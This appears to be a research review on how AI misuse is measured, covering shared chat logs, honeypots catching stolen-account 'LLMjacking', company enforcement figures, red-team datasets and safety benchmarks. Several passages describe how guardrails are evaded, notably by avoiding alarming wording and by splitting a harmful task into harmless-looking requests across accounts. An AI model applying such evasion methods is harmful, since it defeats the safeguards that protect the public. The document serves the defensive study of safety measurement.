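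Much of the gap between Grok's rate and ChatGPT's seems to come from what the chatbots write, so it doesn't show that Grok's users attempt misuse two and a half times as often. *ShareChat* reports that OpenAI's classifier flagged 4.0% of messages from Grok's users and 2.8% of messages from ChatGPT's users, a ratio of about 1.4. The classifier flagged 6.3% of Grok's replies and 2.9% of ChatGPT's, a ratio of about 2.2.

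### Different classifiers on the same chats

The *sharetrawl* maintainers also ran several classifiers over individual messages, from users and chatbots alike.

| Classifier | Rule for flagging | Share of messages scored | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | Toxicity score of at least 0.5 | 79.9% | 1.69% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | Probability of "unsafe" of at least 0.9 | 79.9% | 4.80% |
| OpenAI moderation | The classifier's own decision | 57.4% | 2.79% |
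| Two-stage language models | The stored decision | 98.7% | 2.98% |

Detoxify and Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, scored the same 1,985,426 messages from one log. Llama Guard flagged 95,373 and Detoxify flagged 33,645. Differences in how people behave can't explain this gap, because the messages were the same. Detoxify looks for abusive language, so it can miss a polite request for something dangerous.

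The OpenAI figure is harder to compare because the classifier had not finished scoring the files. It was working through them in order, so platforms near the beginning count for more than they should.

Toxicity rates also depend on the cut-off. *ShareChat* used Detoxify with a cut-off of 0.1, as WildChat did, while *sharetrawl* used 0.5. A higher cut-off flags less text as toxic, so a difference between the Detoxify rates of these two shared-link logs may not reflect a difference in how people behaved.

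The choice of classifier can change whether users or chatbots appear to produce more of the harmful text. In *ShareChat*, Detoxify flagged 4.1% of user messages and 1.6% of replies, while OpenAI's classifier flagged 2.9% of user messages and 3.2% of replies. Someone deciding whether to put a guardrail on prompts or on answers could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same conversations.

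### Open servers and stolen accounts

People who run an AI model on their own computer can bypass the guardrails of commercial services. Some accidentally expose their prompts to the internet. UpGuard (2025), a security company, looked for servers running llama.cpp, a free program for running open models. It found about 400 at any one time in March 2025, and 117 of them let anyone read the most recent prompts.

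Most of these prompts were of no interest. Fifty servers showed a standard test question about physics and 44 showed nothing. By far the longest prompts came from three chatbots set up for erotic role-play. UpGuard checked two of them every minute for 24 hours and collected 952 different messages in 108 scenarios, five of which involved fictional children.

Only three of the 117 servers were set up for erotic role-play, but it dominated the servers that people were actually using. The owners were probably hobbyists, since the servers' internet addresses were spread across many providers rather than concentrated among the big cloud companies. It is not known how many people wrote the messages.

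Stolen accounts gave a similar picture in 2024. Thieves were running expensive AI models on companies' cloud accounts, but the victims could not tell what the thieves were using them for. Krebs on Security (2024) explained that Amazon's cloud service did not record prompts by default and that none of the victims the security firm Permiso studied had turned on full recording. For *When AI Gets Hijacked*, Permiso therefore set up a decoy account that recorded prompts and left its access key where thieves would find it.

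In two days in August 2024, the decoy received more than 75,000 successful requests. Almost all were sexual role-play, and a small percentage involved the sexual exploitation of children. Nearly all the requests came from a single internet address. Permiso concluded that someone was running a role-play service on stolen access and passing along its customers' messages. All of these requests count as a single case if cases are counted by operation. The customers may not have known that the access was stolen.

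Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) found much the same in a separate set of recorded prompts. About 95% were role-play, mostly with adult content. It describes buyers of stolen access who had lost their own accounts or lived in sanctioned countries. One user was apparently a student at a Russian university, working on a chatbot to give students their timetables and grades. Because his request was harmless, a guardrail that checks prompts should not have stopped it, even though he was using stolen access.

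Some thieves checked whether an account was recording prompts and stayed away if it was, so these decoys probably missed the more careful ones.

*OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) used a different decoy and attracted very different traffic. It ran four fake servers that imitated Ollama, another program for running models at home. Between June and September 2026, the servers received 290,887 requests from 2,793 addresses. About 79% were just queries about the servers' software or models. Only 19 prompts were toxic. Most prompts were trivial, such as sums or requests to repeat a word, which suggests that automated programs were checking whether the servers worked.

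The fake servers had no model behind them and gave canned replies, so anyone who wanted real help would soon have left. The servers also received 501 requests to download models altered to stop them refusing. Those visitors may have had harmful plans that they never typed. Elzer and colleagues recorded almost no sexual role-play or fraud, while Permiso recorded role-play almost exclusively. Much of this difference comes from the bait, since Permiso's decoy offered free use of a powerful commercial model, while Elzer and colleagues' servers could barely hold a conversation.

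### What leaks could show

A leak of an app's whole database comes closest to removing users' choice over which chats are seen. 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations* reported in 2026 that Chat & Ask AI, an app that connects users to models from several companies, had exposed 300 million messages from more than 25 million people. A security researcher analysed a million of the messages. The database held users' complete chat histories, so within this app a chat should have been about equally likely to be captured whatever harm it involved.

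In principle, that makes it a better sample than any log in which users choose what to reveal. But 404 Media's examples, which include questions about suicide, drug manufacture and hacking, don't show how common each kind was. Someone who asks about suicide may also be in danger and need help, which is different from misuse.

Other leaks come from services built for a single purpose. In 2026 someone posted a database from MyLovely.AI, an app for generating sexual images and videos, on a dark-web forum. According to Malwarebytes' *NSFW app leak exposes 70,000 prompts linked to individual users*, it contained 113,000 explicit prompts. A sample like this is useless for estimating what share of misuse is sexual, because the app is designed to produce sexual content.

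### What these chats add, and the privacy objections

Compared with opt-in logs, shared links add recent conversations, a wider range of chatbots and coverage of rarer harms. *sharetrawl* has only 483 cyber and 326 CBRN conversations, few enough for a team to read them all and pick out the genuine misuse attempts. The leaked servers and decoy accounts add a kind of use that commercial providers try to block, including role-play about children, which the *sharetrawl* maintainers screen out. None of these sources has produced much evidence of organised fraud, so the consent form can't be the only reason opt-in logs contain so little.

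The main objection to using shared links is that people may not have understood what sharing meant. In August 2025, 404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google* described shared chats containing confidential contracts and intimate conversations. 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats* then reported that the Internet Archive held many more.

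*Chatbot Confessions* (Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues, 2026) found private data in 8.1% of 100,342 shared conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot. The researchers took the public backlash as a sign that many users had not knowingly published their chats, so they analysed the text only on their own machines, released none of it and planned to delete it after publication. This protects the users but prevents others from checking the results or training a guardrail on the chats.

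The *ShareChat* researchers, by contrast, published the conversations after removing personal details, arguing that users had created the links voluntarily. Their automatic audit still flagged possible personal details in about 5% of messages, but most were false alarms in a sample the researchers checked by hand. *sharetrawl* contains personal information, as its maintainers acknowledge. They must approve each request for access, and they delete conversations when the people in them ask, but this doesn't help people who don't know their chats are in the log.

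Using stolen data is much harder to defend. The users of MyLovely.AI published nothing, and the stolen files linked nearly 70,000 prompts to individual user IDs. Each new copy of the files increases the risk of exposure or blackmail. Researchers can find plenty of sexual requests in the opt-in logs, so they gain little from using these files.

Companies may be unable to use the shared-link logs anyway. Both are licensed only for non-commercial use, so a company would need separate permission to train a commercial guardrail on them.

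## What AI companies count across all their users

AI companies can count misuse among nearly all their users, including people who would never visit a research site or publish a chat. Whether a company counts a misuse attempt depends mainly on whether its classifiers or investigators recognise it. But companies publish only a small part of what they find, and most of the figures they publish are not counts of misuse attempts.

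### Banned accounts

Anthropic publishes half-yearly enforcement totals on a page it calls the Transparency Hub.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
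| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Anthropic's bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods. Misuse attempts may have increased, but bans would also rise if Anthropic gained users, got better at detecting violations or enforced more of its rules. The totals aren't broken down by harm, so they don't show which of these happened.

Anthropic has also broadened its stated grounds for a ban. In August 2025 it cited only violations of its Usage Policy, which sets out what people may not do with Claude. By January 2026 it also cited its consumer and commercial terms and its policy on supported regions, the places where it offers the service. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) describes complaints from people who said they had lost their accounts after proving their identity with Russian documents. The article appeared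 in October, after the period covered by the latest figures, but it illustrates the problem with treating bans as a count of misuse attempts. A Russian passport may be evidence that someone is using Claude from an unsupported country, but not that they tried to misuse it.

Even bans under Anthropic's Usage Policy cover a wide range of behaviour. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic removed a network of automated accounts that generated keywords to raise websites' search rankings. The accounts' coordination broke the rules, although no individual conversation did. Anthropic also banned accounts for reselling access to Claude. Most of the election-related activity it removed before the 2024 US elections was general campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which is usually legal but against Anthropic's rules.

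Sexual content, which dominated the flagged messages in WildChat, may account for relatively few bans. Anthropic prohibits sexually explicit content but, according to Tamkin and colleagues, generally does not ban an account for a single violation. OpenAI described a similar approach in its EU report for 2024. It banned accounts for severe violations, such as uploading child sexual abuse material, while an automated system tracked lesser violations and warned users before they lost access. Ban counts therefore give more weight to severe, repeated or coordinated behaviour than counts of flagged messages do.

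Appeals are only a rough guide to how many bans were mistakes. Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans in the first half of 2026, about 0.4% of all its bans in that period. If all the bans were mistaken as often as the appealed ones, about 1.2 million would have been mistakes. That is probably too high, because people who believe they did nothing wrong have more reason to appeal than people who run spam accounts. But some innocent users may have given up, so the true figure could be well above 42,000.

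### Child-safety reports

AI companies report child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for such reports. In these reports, at least, the type of harm is clear. Anthropic reported 421 pieces of content in the second half of 2024, 613 in the first half of 2025 and 5,005 in the second half of 2025. Its figure for January to June 2026 is 15,079, but that counts reports rather than pieces of content, so it isn't directly comparable with the earlier figures.

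Anthropic's methods changed as well. Until mid-2025, its page mentioned only hash matching, which turns an uploaded file into a short code and compares it with the codes of known abuse images. It has since added classifiers that can recognise new images. Of the 15,079 reports in early 2026, 12,614 (84%) came from hash matching and 2,018 from the classifier for new material. Another 193 concerned grooming, enticement, trafficking or imminent risk to a child. The remaining 254 are unexplained.

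Hash matching accounts for a large share mostly because of how the tool works. It is very good at finding copies of already identified files, but it can't detect a typed request for a sexual story about a child, because there is no file to compare. The 84% therefore doesn't mean that uploads of known images are more common than text requests. A team training a text guardrail would learn little from these reports, even if it could lawfully see the material.

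OpenAI's figures are larger and have risen quickly. According to Briefly's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*, OpenAI sent NCMEC 947 reports in the first half of 2024 and 75,027 in the first half of 2025. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives 126,597 for the first half of 2026. Between the 2024 and 2025 periods, reports grew 79-fold, but pieces of content grew only 23-fold, from 3,252 to 74,559. The average report covered more than three pieces of content in the 2024 period and about one in the 2025 period, so part of the rise in reports came from spreading the content over more of them.

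The number of reports also isn't the number of offenders. OpenAI says it may file several reports about the same user or file, and that it sends supplementary reports when it has more information about an egregious case. It reports requests as well as uploads, so its total also includes behaviour that hash matching would miss. OpenAI filed more than eight times as many reports as Anthropic in early 2026, but this doesn't mean its users were eight times as likely to offend, because the two companies have such different users, products and reporting practices.

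### Reports required by EU law

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online services to publish data on how they moderate content. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) announced the first round of reports in a common format, due in February 2026. These reports come closer to a breakdown by harm than the ban totals do.

OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* describes how the company categorizes its moderation by type of violation, detection method and restriction applied. OpenAI and Anthropic both put their figures in separate spreadsheets, and neither company's overview document has a table that breaks them down by type of harm.

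The counting rules would make such a table hard to interpret as a measure of misuse. OpenAI counts two actions if it removes a shared chat and closes the account behind it. It also records warnings as suspensions of service. It files each content report under the category the reporter chose, even if its reviewers later find a different violation or none.

Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only the Claude.ai features subject to the law, from May to December 2025. It includes web addresses that Anthropic's search provider blocked. These blocks may reflect a website's content rather than what a Claude user was trying to do. Anthropic notes that the official template does not always suit a service like Claude.ai.

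How a company looks for violations also affects its totals for each harm. In its report for 2024, OpenAI said it used a version of its moderation classifier on shared conversations and on GPTs, the customised chatbots that users can build and publish. It relied at least partly on human investigators to find fraud. If a company assigned more investigators to fraud, its fraud total could rise even if users' behaviour did not change.

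### Studies that classify chats without human readers

Companies have also studied ordinary use by having language models sort conversations that no researcher reads. In Anthropic's Clio, which Tamkin and colleagues introduced in 2024, a model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details. Software then converts each summary into a list of numbers and clusters conversations whose numbers are similar. A model titles and describes each cluster, and the system arranges the clusters from broad topics to narrow ones. On 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics were known in advance, Clio recovered the right categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing.

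The main study used a random sample of a million conversations from the free and Pro versions of Claude.ai. It excluded business accounts and everyone who reached Claude through the API, which lets developers build the model into their own software. Web and mobile app development made up over 10% of the conversations, and writing, research and education were also common. Tamkin and colleagues don't report what share of all the conversations involved misuse.

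Anthropic also ran Clio on WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, the two best-known opt-in logs. Coding made up 15% to 25% of conversations in both logs and in Anthropic's own Claude data. WildChat contained many requests for image-generator prompts. LMSYS-Chat-1M contained more conversations that explicitly tested what a model could or would do, which supports the view that many visitors to the LMSYS site were amateur testers.

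Clio's privacy rules would have hidden rare misuse from the published results, because the system discards clusters that contain too few conversations or accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of whether Clio's output can leak private information, gives a cluster of fewer than 50 chats as an example of one too small to keep. In a sample of a million conversations, that threshold would remove any cluster making up less than 1 in 20,000. Attempts to build a biological weapon could easily be rarer than this and still matter a great deal.

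For its own safety investigations, Anthropic turns these thresholds off and can trace a cluster back to individual accounts. It found a group of accounts this way that were all using the same complex prompt for sexually explicit role-play. Soon after it released a feature that lets Claude operate a computer in October 2024, Anthropic also ran Clio on conversations that used the feature, to look for misuse its testers had not anticipated. Tamkin and colleagues caution, however, that a method based on patterns across many conversations is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

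Clio also provided a rare public check of a company's safety classifiers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated how concerning conversations were on a scale from 1 to 5, and Tamkin and colleagues compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. But the classifiers flagged only 60% of the conversations in a cluster about writing an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. If the two clusters were the same size and every conversation in them broke the rules, counting flags would make the novel-writing look almost twice as common as the role-play.

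The classifiers also flagged harmless conversations about job applications, network programming and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. Tamkin and colleagues treated Claude's scores as the correct answers, so the comparison could not reveal mistakes that both Claude and the classifiers made.

The equivalent study of ChatGPT is *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025). It used about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025, according to Harvard's summary. Software removed personal information, and language models sorted the messages into categories. Chatterji and colleagues describe their sample as representative, but United Nations University points out that it leaves out business and education accounts, people under 18, and anyone who used ChatGPT without logging in.

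The study covers what people use ChatGPT for and does not estimate how many of them are attempting misuse. Sorting by purpose wouldn't necessarily reveal misuse, since a scammer's request for a translation would count as translation.

*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published by OpenAI in October 2025, estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations that include explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That is about 1.2 million people, based on the 800 million weekly users OpenAI reported that month. OpenAI also estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Here too, the share depends on whether users or messages are counted, since only about 0.05% of messages contained signs of suicidal thoughts or intent.

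Most of these people probably need help and are not attempting misuse. A guardrail trained to put their conversations in the same category as fraud or malware could cut people off when they most need a careful answer.

### Safety tests that use real conversations

OpenAI also uses its traffic to test new models before release and publishes the results in system cards, the safety documents that accompany its models. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) draws on two samples of conversations, chosen in very different ways.

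OpenAI chose cases for its "challenging" sample that its existing models were not yet handling well, so a common request that those models already refused reliably would be unlikely to appear. On this sample, GPT-5.5 avoided disallowed answers 99.3% of the time for requests about nonviolent illicit behaviour, 92.5% for sexual content and 82.2% for harassment. OpenAI warns that these error rates do not represent average traffic. The sample is useful for finding weaknesses but can't show which misuse is most frequent.

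The second sample is meant to be broadly representative of recent traffic. Using the method that Williams and colleagues tested, OpenAI had GPT-5.5 write new final replies to people's conversations with GPT-5.4 Thinking. It estimated that about 0.056% of GPT-5.5's replies would potentially violate OpenAI's harassment policy without other safeguards. On the challenging sample, the failure rate for harassment was 17.8%, about 300 times as high. Treating that sample as ordinary traffic would greatly overstate how often the model produces harassment.

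Both figures count the model's answers, so neither measures how often people attempt misuse. If the model got better at refusing, misuse could appear to decline, as in WildChat after the June 2023 model update.

Small changes between system cards are also hard to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) estimated that 99.9534% of that model's replies would comply with the harassment policy, a violation rate of about 0.047%. This is lower than the 0.056% for GPT-5.5, but the two estimates used conversations from different periods, and OpenAI says the method sometimes has significant biases.

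OpenAI has continued to use both approaches. Its July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 includes forecasts, based on simulated deployment, of changes in disallowed content. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra responded more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to challenging requests from production traffic and human red-teaming. A combined score like this can show that a model has improved, but it doesn't separate real users' requests from those that testers wrote.

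The test results also depend on how each company defines a violation. GPT-5.5 scored poorly on hate in the challenging sample, which OpenAI traced to requests to translate text with disallowed content. OpenAI's policies allow such translations, but Anthropic treated translations of sexually explicit text as violations when it checked its classifiers with Clio. Two companies could therefore receive similar translation requests and publish different violation rates.

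### Classifier errors and outside checks

A company can classify so many conversations that random sampling error almost disappears, but errors by the classifier remain. Let p be the prevalence of misuse attempts among conversations, r the share of those attempts that the classifier flags, and q the share of harmless conversations that it flags by mistake. The flag rate f is then

f = p·r + (1 − p)·q

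and if r and q are known, the prevalence is

p = (f − q) / (r − q)

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 conversations contains a misuse attempt, and that the classifier flags 60% of those conversations and 0.2% of harmless ones. It would flag about 0.26% of all conversations, and more than three quarters of the flags would be false alarms. In a random sample of a million conversations, chance would rarely move the flag rate by more than 0.01 percentage points. But if the company updated its classifier and halved the rate of false alarms, the flag rate would drop to about 0.16%. This could look like a large fall in misuse, even though users' behaviour had not changed.

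If a classifier has not learned to recognise some harm, it flags attempts at it no more often than harmless text. In the formula, r then equals q, and the flag rate contains no information about prevalence. This can easily happen with a new kind of misuse, because Anthropic builds its classifiers to detect specific types of violation.

A company could estimate r and q by having people label a random sample of conversations. If a harm is as rare as 1 in 100,000 conversations, reviewers would have to read about ten million to find a hundred examples. They would also read millions of private chats from people who had done nothing wrong, which systems like Clio are designed to avoid.

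Sometimes a company doesn't run its classifiers on all of its traffic. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers for chemical and biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Because these workers were vetted, they may have been less likely than the general public to attempt misuse, but a count based on those classifiers would have missed any attempts they made.

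Outsiders can't repeat any of these measurements because they don't have the conversations. EU law may partly change this. The European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" on 31 August 2026, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the stricter rules, according to Pinsent Masons, a law firm. *ChatGPT is now a very large online search engine in the EU* (Fernandez, 2026) explains that these rules include a yearly independent audit and data access for approved researchers. An auditor with a random sample of conversations could check how much misuse OpenAI's classifiers miss. But the designation treats ChatGPT as a search engine, so the new access may cover search results better than the private chats in which people attempt misuse.

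## Red-team prompts and safety benchmarks

Outside researchers can't use the conversations that AI companies keep private, so many write harmful requests themselves. Companies do this too, to test a new model before anyone can misuse it. Red-team corpora therefore contain imitations of misuse attempts, and the share of each type of harm depends on what the organisers asked for and what the writers thought of.

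### Paid crowd workers

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic paid 324 crowd workers in the United States to attack its early chatbots. Each worker talked to a model for about four turns and tried "to get it to say obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". Most earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for a set of five conversations. Together they produced 38,961 attacks.

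The instructions suggested a few topics but mostly left the choice to the workers. Reviewers tagged a random sample of 1,000 attacks by topic. The most common tags were discrimination, hate speech, violence, non-violent unethical behaviour such as lying, and bullying. Child abuse, self-harm and terrorism were less common. The researchers saw no attacks that asked for harmful computer code, although the models had learned some Python.

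These results probably reflect the task more than what people want from chatbots. Anthropic asked for offensive statements and encouraged workers to avoid topics they found too upsetting, which probably reduced the number of attacks about child abuse. Workers were paid by the set, which rewarded speed, so some reused a template that asked for an insulting term for a given group, starting with a given letter. About 50 people wrote 80% of the attacks, or roughly 620 each. Ganguli and colleagues think workers might have tried attacks involving code if more of them had been experts or if the instructions had hinted at it.

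### Prompts written by researchers and models

Language models can write such prompts more cheaply. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) introduced AdvBench, a set of 520 prompts written by an "uncensored" model, meaning one without the usual tendency to refuse. The researchers wrote 50 harmful requests by hand, then repeatedly showed the model five of them, chosen at random, and asked for ten more.

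The model that wrote AdvBench's prompts often produced the same request more than once. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, counted 24 prompts that ask for bomb-making instructions, about 5% of the total. That share doesn't measure how many real misuse attempts concern bombs. Another prompt asks for an eco-terrorism attack that would damage the environment, although eco-terrorists aim to protect it.

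Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) based the prompts in *HarmBench* on companies' rules instead. They had GPT-4 summarise the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI, then used the summary to guide the prompts they wrote. Of the 400 text prompts, 200 are plain requests and 100 come with background material, such as the profile of a voter for whom the model should write a misleading email. The other 100 ask for copyrighted text, and that one-quarter share reflects only how many prompts the researchers allotted to copyright. None of the seven topic categories is for sexual content.

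Mazeika and colleagues removed or rewrote requests that many people might make for good reasons. One of their examples is a request for encryption functions, which both ransomware and security software need. This filter makes scoring easier, since a model should refuse everything that remains. But it also removes "gray zone" requests like the ones from malware developers described in OpenAI's report.

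StrongREJECT, a benchmark by Souly and colleagues, has a similar gap. They compared five providers' policies and chose six categories: illegal goods and services, non-violent crimes, hate and harassment, disinformation, violence, and sexual content. They then collected 313 prompts, with at least 50 in each category, so each category makes up between about 16% and 20% of the benchmark.

StrongREJECT kept a prompt only if the latest models from the major providers refused it, which excluded any request that those models usually answered. This is reasonable for a benchmark that measures whether jailbreaks work, since that can only be tested on requests the model would otherwise refuse. As training data, though, StrongREJECT would mostly teach a guardrail to recognise requests that other guardrails already catch.

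The two benchmarks also differ in how closely they relate to uplift, the extra harm a person can do with the help of an AI system. Mazeika and colleagues wanted a good share of their prompts to be ones a search engine could not answer. In a small test, one of them tried to answer 20 prompts from each of three datasets using Google, and succeeded for half of the AdvBench prompts and none of the HarmBench prompts with background material. Souly and colleagues instead chose questions that someone with internet access could answer well within an hour, so that researchers could check the models' answers and publish them safely.

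### Public contests

Contests bring in many more writers. In *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) used two public datasets from red-teaming events at DEF CON, a hacker convention, with 6,399 examples from 2023 and 72,050 from 2024. They read a sample of these, along with chats from a site where people posted their ChatGPT conversations, and found that most were not attacks. Many people were asking general-knowledge questions or finding out what the system could do, perhaps before trying to break it. A team that labelled every contest prompt as harmful would train its classifier to flag ordinary questions.

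Creo and colleagues also compared jailbreaks with ordinary conversations on measures such as length, vocabulary and readability, and found mostly negligible differences. However, they counted a conversation as a jailbreak only if its user messages scored as toxic, so a polite request for malware would have counted as ordinary. The largest differences between datasets were between the two DEF CON events. A contest's rules and format may therefore affect the text at least as much as whether the writers are hackers or members of the public.

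### How quotas determine the shares

People who design a safety test can decide in advance how much of each kind of harm it includes. For example, Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes Beam, a language model that anyone can download, and a safety test with 100 conversations for each of 15 kinds of harm. People working through three data vendors wrote all 1,500 conversations.

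For each harm, 60 of the conversations are single prompts and 40 have several turns. Half of the single prompts are deliberately harmless, so that Reflection can also catch models that refuse too much. Every longer conversation includes at least one harmful turn. About half of the conversations are adversarial, meaning the writer plays a user trying to get around the model's safeguards.

Each harm therefore makes up a fifteenth of the test, or 6.7%. Biological, chemical, and radiological and nuclear weapons are three separate categories, so together they make up 20%. In the shared-link log *sharetrawl*, the same group of harms appeared in only 2% of flagged conversations. Adult sexual content makes up 6.7% of the test but 88.51% of the user messages that OpenAI's classifier flagged in WildChat. Reflection set the shares in its test by design, so they contain no information about what users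 ask for.

The quotas also affect the results. Reflection reports that Beam responded to 88.9% of harmful requests by refusing or redirecting the user to something safe. This average gives each of the 15 harms the same weight. The table below shows how the averages for Beam and two other open models change if sexual content has the weight it had in WildChat and the other 14 harms share the remaining weight equally.

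| Model | Sexual content refused or redirected | Average for the other 14 harms | Average with equal weights | Average with WildChat's weight for sexual content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam | 96.0% | 88.4% | 88.9% | 95.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 92.2% | 79.8% | 80.6% | 90.8% |
| Muse Glimmer | 71.4% | 86.7% | 85.7% | 73.2% |

Muse Glimmer looks about five percentage points safer than Nemotron 3 Ultra with equal weights, but almost 18 points less safe with WildChat's weight. Neither ranking is the correct one, since WildChat is a poor guide to the true mix and many of its sexual messages may be milder than those in this test. For anyone concerned about a particular harm, the relevant figure is the rate for that harm, not the average.

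Beam complied with 81.5% of the harmless requests in Reflection's own test, all of which touch on sensitive subjects. But when Reflection ran Beam on 100,000 real prompts from WildChat as a stand-in for ordinary traffic, it refused or redirected only 3.4% of them. The test exposes a weakness that most users would seldom encounter, and the WildChat result is a rough estimate of how often they would. Some of the prompts Beam refused or redirected may have been harmful, because the public WildChat release excludes only conversations that classifiers flagged as toxic.

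Reflection also checked how realistic its test was by counting how often Beam's reasoning or answers mentioned being tested. Except on the jailbreak prompts, the rate was about the same as on WildChat prompts. This is mildly reassuring about the prompts' wording, but Reflection notes that a model may detect a test without mentioning it.

### Alarming words and near-copies

The older benchmarks have a more obvious problem with wording. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) looked at the most frequent words and phrases in AdvBench and HarmBench and found that the prompts rely heavily on openly alarming expressions such as "commit identity theft" and "without getting caught". They argue that a real adversary would avoid such expressions because safety systems detect them so easily. They also found that models refuse far fewer of these requests without the alarming words.

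This matters for training because a guardrail can learn to detect certain words instead of harmful requests. It would then miss a fraudster who politely asks for a fake letter from a bank, and it would flag many of the harmless security questions that Kim and colleagues found in WildChat.

I would expect careful criminals to avoid such phrases, but the audit doesn't show that real adversaries do.

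Golchin and Wetter compared the benchmarks with older research on attackers, not with a sample of actual misuse attempts. Some users are blunt. One LMSYS user asked how to kill a neighbour and get away with it, although that may have been someone testing the model. The malware developers in OpenAI's report started by asking outright for malicious code. A training set should therefore include both blunt and indirect requests.

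The audit's evidence on repetition is stronger because it doesn't depend on assumptions about criminals. Golchin and Wetter measured how similar each prompt was to every other prompt in its dataset. At a strict similarity threshold of 0.95, over 45% of AdvBench prompts were near-copies of another. At a looser threshold of 0.85, about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% in an equally large sample of school mathematics problems. HarmBench was much less repetitive. At the looser threshold, 16% of its prompts had a near-copy, compared with 3.5% of the mathematics problems.

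Repetition may also help explain why benchmark prompts in Kaur's comparison were more than three times as similar to one another as to real LMSYS queries. Near-copies raise the similarity within the benchmarks, while almost any specialised set of prompts would have low similarity to LMSYS queries, because ordinary queries cover so many subjects. A public corpus of real attack traffic would allow a fairer comparison, and Kaur considers building one more urgent than enlarging the benchmarks.

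Kaur also found that, by two other measures of distance, AdvBench and HarmBench were about as far from each other as from the LMSYS queries. This result is harder to explain away than Kaur's other comparison, because we would expect two good samples of the same real attacks to be closer together.

### What a perfect score proves

Suppose a model refuses every prompt in a benchmark. How often might it still fail? Let p be the share of similar prompts on which the model would fail, and n the number of prompts in the benchmark. If the prompts are independent of one another, the chance of a perfect score is

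(1 − p)^n

A model that fails once in 1,000 prompts has a 0.999^520, or 59%, chance of a perfect score on AdvBench. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible, Kaur sets the chance of a perfect score to 5% and solves for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/520) = 0.57%

If a model gets a perfect score on 520 prompts, we can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about one in 174 similar prompts. Ruling out rarer failures takes many more prompts.

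| True failure rate | Chance of a perfect score on 520 prompts | Prompts needed to bring that chance to about 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 299,572 |

Kaur still sees some use for benchmarks. If a model fails on one prompt in 100, a benchmark the size of AdvBench will almost certainly reveal it. But a benchmark of any practical size provides little information about failures that happen once in 100,000 prompts, and even that rate could be too high for prompts about biological weapons.

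A benchmark gives weaker evidence about each of its categories than about the whole, because each category has fewer prompts. StrongREJECT has as few as 50 prompts in a category, and a perfect score on 50 prompts rules out only failure rates above 5.8%.

Near-copies weaken it further, because a model that refuses one version of a prompt will probably refuse the next. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of prompts by

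1 + (m − 1)·ρ

where m is the average number of prompts in a group of similar ones, and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. With ten prompts to a group and a correlation of 0.1, AdvBench's 520 prompts are worth about 274 independent ones. The highest plausible failure rate after a perfect score then rises from 0.57% to roughly 1.1%. This is only an approximation, but it shows that even a modest amount of repetition nearly halves the value of the benchmark.

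### Misuse spread over many requests

Most benchmarks test one prompt at a time, so a model could pass all of them and still help with a harmful project. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* that people who misuse AI often divide a task into small requests that look harmless on their own. For instance, fraudsters applying for jobs under false identities have asked for cover letters and help with interview questions, as honest applicants do.

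More realistic wording in single prompts won't solve this problem. If a training set labels the request for a cover letter as harmful, the guardrail will refuse job seekers, but otherwise it will help the fraudsters. Brown and colleagues therefore recommend a form of account-level detection, although users can try to evade it by spreading requests over several accounts.

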